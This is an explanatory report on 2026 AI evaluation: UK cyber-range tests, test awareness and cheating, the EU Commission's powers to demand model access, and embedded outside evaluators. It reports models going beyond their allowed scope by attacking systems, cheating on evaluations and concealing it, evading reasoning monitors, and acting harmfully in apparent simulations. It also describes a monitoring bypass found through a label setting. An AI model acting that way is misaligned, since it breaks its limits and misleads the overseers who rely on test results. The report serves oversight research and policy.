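Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The testers then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet, so vague instructions can't fully explain its behaviour.

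Simulation protects outsiders and lets testers run the same situation dozens of times with different instructions, which they could not responsibly do on the live internet. But it is less realistic. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an attack in which a simulated reviewer fell for the false identities and approved the code. The human maintainer in July had refused. The rate of completed attacks therefore depends partly on how gullible the simulated people are, so it does not predict how often attacks would succeed against real people.

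OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This may be consistent with the British result, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in one respect. OpenAI was describing its alignment evaluations as a whole, while the institute looked closely at one kind of failure it already knew about.

A later British range, Zero Energy, shows both what simulation can contain and what it omits. It represents a company network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones, the range that Mythos had completed in spring. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported in December that all the runs took place with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. (Even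 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%.)

The network had automated protection but no human defenders, real users or cloud services, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. This made the score harder to interpret, but it put no outsiders at risk because the test ran without internet access.

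### Models that recognise or cheat a test

The institute named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, because a model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently. It may behave better because it treats the task as a graded test, or worse because it treats its actions as harmless.

Anthropic met this problem when it rebuilt parts of its incidents as tests. In one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might refuse to do the same to a real target. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation during the original incident, when it was on the real internet.

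Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Some models also reason about how a tester will grade them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this, and in September the company added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

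Cheating usually makes a model look better than it is. AISI's 21 July post, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. All five models in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks training methods matter a good deal.

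To find cheating, the institute has a second language model read the full record of each run and flag suspicious actions. Staff checked this monitor against cases that they had found by hand, and they also read transcripts themselves before publishing any capability result. The monitor misses some cases, so its figures are minimums. If it catches a share *s* of the runs with cheating and raises no false alarms, then

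true rate = detected rate / *s*

With a monitor that caught 80% of cases, for example, a detected rate of 14.1% would mean a true rate of about 17.6%.

Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. Models did not always admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The institute could not check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning, so a developer's decision about access can limit how well a tester detects cheating.

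NIST reported that the American unit also found cheating and built a tool to search its old transcripts for it. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and checking for it slows testers down.

To the best of the British institute's knowledge, undetected cheating by a model has not affected any published result. That assurance depends on the ability to detect cheating, which may get worse. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, and its checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. It has since added tests modelled on the incidents. Such tests can catch a known failure when it recurs, but the British institute says that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical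 question.

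## The European Commission's power to demand access (from August 2026)

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained legal powers that the British and American units lack. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission can now demand documents from a developer, demand access to a model for its own testers, order changes to a model or its withdrawal from the European market, and fine a company that refuses. It sent its first demands for information within the month. By December there was no public sign that it had begun to test a model under these powers.

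### The steps in the law

The European Commission's document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers "a first tool of choice". The AI Office had held these dialogues since August 2025 and said it would continue and, if anything, intensify them after gaining its enforcement powers. Companies that decline to take part are not fined for it, but they risk closer attention.

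When talks with a provider are not enough, the European Commission can use four articles of the AI Act: Article 91 to request information, Article 92 to conduct evaluations, Article 93 to request corrective measures and Article 101 to impose fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or measures, but it never has to.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act already requires a provider to write, and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply" the information. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

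Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check whether the provider complies, but only if the information the Office gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks to the Union, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground requires no earlier request for information but covers only models in the systemic-risk class. On either ground, the Office must first consult the member states' AI Board but doesn't need its agreement.

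Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to meet its duties on matters such as documentation and copyright, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it can't order a company to strengthen its safeguards just because an outside tester has reported that they are weak. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, even though that is a much harsher measure. It requires only that the withdrawal be necessary and appropriate, though a court would probably still expect strong evidence.

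A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle a case without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and Christoph estimated that for Alphabet, Google's parent, it would exceed €9 billion. He also gave a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request or deny access, but the text in force has no such tier. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking one of the Act's main duties, so a company with something to hide can't count on a smaller fine for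 refusing. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

| Step | Must the Commission take it? | Must the provider cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal compliance dialogue | No | No |
| Structured dialogue | No | No fine for declining |
| Request for information | Only before an evaluation to check compliance | Yes |
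| Consultation of the AI Board | Yes, before any evaluation | Not involved |
| Evaluation | Only before ordering a provider to reduce a systemic risk | Yes, by giving access |
| Corrective measures | No | Yes |
| Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | Yes, before any fine | May reply |

### What an access decision can require

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces by which software sends queries to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so the Commission had no procedure for evaluating models during the first eight days it had the power to do so.

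To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- queries through an API
- internal access at the company
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it.

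The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and that is not the upper limit. In 2025, the British testers got some of this access from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies chose what to offer. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. That probably lets the Commission insist on a version of the model without safeguards, though the regulation doesn't mention one.

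The decision can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which affect how long testing takes. At the British institute's limit for Mythos, 100 attempts on a simulated network could use ten billion tokens. To finish them in 30 days, testers would need about 3,900 tokens a second. If a provider granted access but limited testers to 100 tokens a second, the same work would take more than three years.

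The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. The British institute had to ask developers for guarantees about such logging. The Commission's testers would then need to keep their own thorough records, because the incidents of summer 2026 showed how much investigators depend on a full transcript when an agent misbehaves.

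A company might challenge the regulation itself, arguing that the Commission had given itself more power than the Act allows because Article 92 doesn't mention weights, hosting infrastructure or employee-level access. The Commission could answer that "further appropriate technical means" is deliberately broad, but it would still have to show that the access it wanted was proportionate.

### Who does the testing

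The AI Office can evaluate a model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can select other experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list for later cases, or hire them under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under test or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier appointments by the Commission. None of these disqualifies an expert automatically. An evaluator that did paid work for OpenAI in spring could still test an Anthropic model in autumn, if the Commission was satisfied that the earlier contract didn't compromise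 the evaluator's independence.

That flexibility is probably necessary. The people who know how to test the most capable models have mostly learned by working with the companies that build them. METR, for example, signed an agreement with Anthropic in summer 2026 to investigate its incidents. Christoph thought there were even fewer qualified independent evaluators than officials to oversee them. A strict ban on recent contracts would exclude many of the best testers, but a loose reading would let a company's regular supplier evaluate that company.

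The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment. The provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

### An imagined case from letter to closure

Norvale, an invented American company with a turnover of €20 billion, sells an AI agent in Europe. A German software firm that has built the agent into its own product complains to the AI Office that the agent has been opening accounts on outside websites without instructions. The firm uses a channel for such companies, which the European Commission announced in August in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

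The AI Office has already discussed agents with Norvale informally and sees no use in a structured dialogue. On 1 February the Commission sends a request under Article 91 for all records of unauthorised actions in Norvale's tests, with a four-week deadline. (The Act lets the Commission set the deadline.) Norvale sends summaries that report no serious cases, but leaves out the transcripts they are based on.

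The Office considers this insufficient, so it can now open an evaluation on compliance grounds. It consults the AI Board in March. The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access to the agent with and without its safeguards, the tools Norvale's own staff use to monitor it, and enough capacity to finish in 30 days. It also orders Norvale to stop logging the tests. It appoints two members of the scientific panel and a private firm that last worked for one of Norvale's rivals 14 months earlier. Norvale objects to the private firm, but the Commission keeps it.

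The testers run the agent 100 times on a simulated network in April and May, and it goes out of scope in 12 runs. The true rate is probably between 7% and 20%, by the Wilson method used earlier for Mythos. A rate in that range is hard to reconcile with summaries reporting no serious cases, and the Office now has a serious and substantiated concern.

In June it invites Norvale to a structured dialogue. Norvale offers to restrict the agent to approved addresses and to accept a second test in six months. The Commission makes these commitments binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action on the systemic risk.

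The Commission still doesn't have the missing transcripts. It opens proceedings over Norvale's incomplete answer and sends its preliminary findings on 1 July. It must give Norvale at least 21 days to reply, and the reply can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. The largest possible fine is €600 million. At this stage Norvale can ask to see the Commission's file, and selected outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read even the confidential parts on its behalf. Norvale proves that a routine process had deleted the transcripts before the request arrived. The Commission hears the German firm's views, finds no grounds for a fine and closes the proceedings in October.

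The Commission could reopen the proceedings if Norvale broke its commitments, if its answers were misleading, or if the model's systemic risks changed significantly. The Commission generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total, and court cases suspend it.

This imagined case takes eight months and goes fairly smoothly. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in under five months in 2026, so by October Norvale might have replaced the model the testers examined.

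In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures without waiting for these steps, even before it opens proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. They require a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, and a *prima facie* finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has broken the Act. If a company had followed every rule but its model was still dangerous, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead. Interim measures also have a weaker legal basis than the other powers, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention them.

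### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers much more modestly, sending requests for information to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August 2026. On 1 September it confirmed that more than 30 companies had received them, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

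The more detailed accounts describe two sets. The safety and security set went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Citing a report by Euractiv, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) said that the Commission asked:

- how developers secured their models and the buildings and hardware that housed them
- how they would stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model
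- what access they gave to external evaluators, and what they did about the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitored the use of a model after release.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that some providers had not received these questions, because her officials had been in close dialogue with them in recent months. Some developers may therefore have avoided a formal letter by talking to the Commission informally.

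The copyright set went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these had neither published a detailed summary of their training data, which the Act requires, nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that by 7 August researchers had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 models still lacked one. That figure doesn't have to match the Commission's, which counts companies rather than models.

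Sources disagree about when the AI Office issued the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right for all of them, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is well placed to know because his firm represents AI providers in the EU. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which may explain the later date.

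There was also confusion about whether companies had to answer. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Regnier described them the same way to journalists, as TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported. "Simple" has a legal meaning in the part of the AI Act that covers the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, such as finished chatbots. Under that part, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for answering falsely.

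The rules for models make no such distinction. Article 91 has only one kind of request, for information that the provider "shall supply", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The requests to model providers were therefore binding, whatever their title, as Virkkunen had said in June they would be. A company could still reply that its product was not a general-purpose model under the Act, but Mätzler thought the Office expected companies to have checked this already.

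The requests also provide some evidence about what legal power adds. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, even through the summary of training data that the law already required them to publish (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The replies to the binding letters are not public, so it is unclear whether these companies disclosed more in them than they had shared voluntarily.

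### From September to December

The Commission at first refused to say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Swiss news agency AWP later named both in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* and linked the requests to their models' attacks on other companies. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). etailment also reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with both companies about them.

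In October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Virkkunen insisted that the Union had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escaped control.

This is the latest step on the public record. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could have begun without public notice. ENISA, a separate EU agency for cyber-security, was meanwhile testing Mythos 5 by agreement with Anthropic, not under Article 92.

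A slow start is not surprising. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. Its main duties for the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. None of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously. He had suggested that the AI Office send requests soon after gaining its powers rather than wait for a particular failure, and it sent them within about three weeks.

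### Models outside the Commission's reach

All these powers apply to the "provider" of a model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* defines as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a company makes a model available when it supplies it commercially for others in the EU to use or pass on, even for free. A company that keeps a model out of the EU can therefore argue that the Commission has no right to test it.

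Mythos 5.1 went only to selected American organisations. If it stayed restricted to them, the Commission probably could not demand access to it under Article 92, even though Anthropic sells other models in Europe. This would limit what the new powers could have achieved in the Mythos dispute. Developers are most likely to restrict the most dangerous models, so those may be the hardest for the Commission to access. An attacker in another country could still use such a model against a European hospital.

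Giving up the European market is expensive for a product meant for everyone, so this option probably appeals mainly to developers of specialised or restricted models. The Act also covers models supplied for free, including those with downloadable weights, but a recall can't retrieve copies of the weights that people have already made.

A similar problem arises when a company uses a model only internally. Employees may give the model access to code, computers and the internet long before customers see it, and it can cause harm during this internal use, as the summer's tests showed. The Act applies before release to some extent, because companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The interim measures also suggest that the Commission expects to be able to stop a release in advance. But neither the duty to notify nor the interim measures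 clearly let the Commission test a model that its developer never intends to sell. The British institute has no legal power over such a model either, but it can ask to see one without having to prove that the developer has placed it on any market.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring it into line with the Act, according to EUbusiness.

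The Act covers companies based outside the EU if they sell models there, and the Commission can write to their representatives in Europe. Making them obey is harder. A large American company has European offices, customers and income to lose, but a small foreign developer that publishes weights online might ignore both the letter and the fine.

Access is harder to get when a government forbids its own companies to comply. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off access to two powerful models in June 2026 because of an American national security order. If the Commission had demanded access to one of them under the powers it gained in August, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the American government or the Commission. It could have argued against a fine by saying it hadn't refused by choice, but the Commission still wouldn't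 have had the model.

### Evidence that needs experts to read it

The Commission can also learn very little from access alone. Testers who get the model weights need suitable computers and considerable skill to run the model, remove its safeguards and bring out what it can do. Those who review source code and internal logs must be able to spot what is missing. The AI Office's safety unit was still small, though Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 staff as enforcement began. The July 2026 changes to the Act also increased the Office's workload, because it now supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms.

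A small team would benefit most from questioning the engineers who built a model. Fortune reported that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff, but Articles 91 and 92 do not mention interviews. According to Mondaq, the power to interview people and inspect premises is in the rules for AI systems. ChatGPT is such a system, and OpenAI makes both it and the underlying model, so the AI Office might be able to question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT even where the rules on models gave it only documents and technical access. The product and the model overlap heavily as subjects, and a company's lawyers would probably dispute which one a question was about.

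### Pressure to hold back and to act

In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. The American testing unit's mandate includes guarding against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. Most leading developers are American, so nearly any serious use of Article 92 could cause a trade dispute.

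Asked about American pressure over the AI Act in November 2025, Regnier said for the Commission that the EU listened to concerns but that it was not for a third country to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). He added that a coming package of amendments could address some of the concerns that industry and member states had also raised. That package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. It didn't change the August 2026 date for enforcement against model providers, so if Washington wanted to delay these powers, it failed. The Commission also fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law in July 2026, so it was still prepared to act against a large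 American company.

Others worry that the Commission will be too timid. Before the powers began, Christoph argued that developers would watch the Commission's first months to decide how much to spend on compliance, and that vague assurances instead of binding commitments would show them it wanted to avoid confrontation. He also cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

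So far the Commission has used the power least likely to provoke either side. It sent a questionnaire to more than 30 companies on several continents, which neither singles out American firms nor commits the Commission to anything. Ordering OpenAI or Anthropic to give European officials the weights of its best model would be far more confrontational. The Commission could reduce the political risk by evaluating a European or Chinese model first, but it would have to explain why it had not started with the companies whose agents attacked real organisations that summer.

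## Outside evaluators placed inside companies, and who judges them (autumn 2026)

The European Commission may have no right to test a model that a company uses only internally, and the British and American units can only ask to see one. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. These evaluators come from private firms and non-profits, so governments have to decide which of them to trust and what to do with their findings.

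### Why governments use other people's testers

Governments have too few testers to do all the work themselves. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the University of Oxford, lists four ways to get tests developed. A government can write the tests itself, as the British institute did with its cyber ranges, or work with contractors, as the Commission does. It can also pay third parties through grants, or leave the job to AI companies despite their conflict of interest.

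Outside specialists also know things a company's own staff may not, and can think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Lawmakers have begun to require or regulate outside evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit. California's governor signed two laws in September, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both laws, noted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they test, which can create a conflict of interest.

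### How the AI Office would score evaluators

Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their models. The Code of Practice adds that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with some exceptions. If a company could choose any evaluator, it could meet this duty by hiring a friendly one.

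The AI Office has therefore proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their expertise and independence, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators need expertise in the subject, such as biology or cyber security, and the skills to assess systemic risk. They must also be free from the provider's financial, managerial and operational influence.

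These forms of influence can occur separately. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would lack financial independence. If the developer's executives sat on its board, the problem would be managerial, and if the developer chose its tests or controlled its computers, operational. (These examples are illustrations, not the Office's own criteria.)

The Office presented the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. It had selected 20 organisations for their experience of testing these models or their work on AI governance, and 19 took part. They liked the proposal overall but had questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system, especially the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office responded during the workshop and in a report published on 21 October, and said its views might change as the field develops.

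Unsurprisingly, money and management needed clarifying, because a strict score could exclude any workshop participants that have worked for developers.

How the Office combined the scores would also matter. If it marked qualification and independence out of ten and took the average, an evaluator with 9 for qualification and 3 for independence would get 6, the same as one with 6 for both. Expertise would then make up for dependence on the company, which would be wrong if the purpose is to make the findings credible. A minimum mark for each would prevent this.

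The scores are meant for evaluators that a provider hires. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) says the workshop did not cover the experts the Commission itself may appoint under Article 92. The same firm could therefore face two different tests of its independence.

A good evaluator can still do poor work if the company shows it too little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

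### What testers can see from inside

Embedded evaluation is one way to give outside evaluators more access. The AI Office defines it as giving qualified, independent outsiders employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, so that they can assess systemic risks.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes two early attempts to place outside evaluators inside companies. In one, a person from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting altered the label, and the agent's activity then bypassed the monitoring entirely. METR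 said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester who could only send queries to the model would have had little chance of finding it.

In July and August METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, worked at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions and gaps in their draft report. They couldn't query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

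Embedded evaluators could also examine a model during training, when it may show signs of working against its developer that later disappear even though the tendency remains. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model said it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%, a change that testing only the finished model can't reveal.

### Terms of a stay

The GovAI paper divides access into three sources of evidence and recommends that evaluators check each against the others. Infrastructure access lets them attack the monitors and sandboxes directly. Access to staff lets them ask how the systems work in practice, and perhaps sit in on meetings or read internal messages. Documents such as incident logs and internal test results let them check the company's claims. If the company refuses a request, Charnock and colleagues want it to tell the evaluator why.

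The length of a stay affects the cost and what evaluators learn. A fixed period is easy to plan, but may end just as evaluators find something important. They can instead stay until they have answered the agreed questions, although they and the company may disagree about when that is. The paper prefers a continuous presence because companies keep changing their models, monitoring and agents' permissions. Until that is feasible, it suggests regular reviews, with extra ones after a serious incident or a large jump in capability. If the company chose the timing, it might invite evaluators only when it expected good results.

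The paper also cites industries with resident inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and a federal inspector must be present while a slaughterhouse operates. These precedents support long stays, but they are weaker support for inspectors whom the company chooses and pays, because the nuclear and slaughterhouse inspectors work for the state.

Under the paper's proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

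The paper also mentions an exit clause that could let a company withdraw before publication. This might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress an unfavorable report, which would defeat much of the purpose.

The paper mainly discusses a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a competitor of the developer they assessed, which protects the developer's secrets. To protect the evaluation, they would also need to wait before joining the developer itself. The American banking rule that the paper cites similarly bars certain senior examiners for a year from paid work for banks they have supervised.

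Rotating individual evaluators out after a time would limit how close they get to the company's staff, but it would also lose some of the knowledge that makes a long stay useful. The GovAI paper suggests a milder remedy, which is to have colleagues who are not embedded review the findings periodically.

### Three proposals and one contract

On 18 September, three days before GovAI published its paper, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It asks companies to use independent evaluators, admit several organisations with different views, let them publish, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. On business ties, it is stricter than the GovAI paper's summary. A developer may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it,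 or make payment depend on the findings.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the developer's own safety claims. The evaluator tries to verify or disprove each claim and publishes the result. This gives the work a clear end point and makes it harder for a company to rely on vague assurances, but the evaluator may miss a danger the company has made no claim about.

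As with tests of a model's abilities, finding nothing is weak evidence. Take the claim that models have never tried to subvert their developer during internal use. If evaluators check *n* randomly chosen records and find no case, the true rate *p* could still be as high as the value at which they would have had a 5% chance of finding none:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If evaluators found no attempts in 10,000 records, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 attempts in a million records. This assumes they would recognise every attempt they saw.

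Apollo has since agreed to test this claim and three others at OpenAI. The table compares the terms of that pilot with what GovAI and the Forum proposed.

| | GovAI paper | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | At least the monitoring of internal agents, limits on what they can do, and model alignment | AI systems, serious incidents, and how companies train, deploy and oversee models | Four claims about models subverting their developer |
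| Access | Equal to internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Equal to highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data | Agreed models, periods and materials, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Length | Continuous | Not set | Four months |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Methods, findings, evidence and terms of access | Two reports |
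| Redaction | Sensitive information only | For a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

The proposals also differ on who hears about a serious problem. The Forum wants evaluators to have direct access to company boards and other privileged oversight bodies. Under the proposal in GovAI's paper, an unresolved concern would go first to a senior employee, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company still failed to act. That last step would give a regulator something to investigate, though it would probably reduce candour.

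### The pledges and what followed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to give an outside review team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access. Both companies later signed the White House accord, which includes a voluntary commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

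Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, which helped the British institute with its early safeguard tests and is now part of Accenture, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. This looks like the sort of commercial tie that the Forum's letter rules out. Faculty may still do good work, but a critical reader has an obvious reason to discount a favourable report. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were unsettled, and was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work.

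OpenAI had a more public dispute. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees careful about what they tell an evaluator.

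On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
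- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Apollo's part alone is 24 person-months, about 35 times as much as METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic. But six people with limited access may still miss what one person with the right permissions would find.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. The stays are short, and evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. None of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The three dismissed researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

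The details of Apollo's agreement support much of this criticism. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides. If an employee reveals something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

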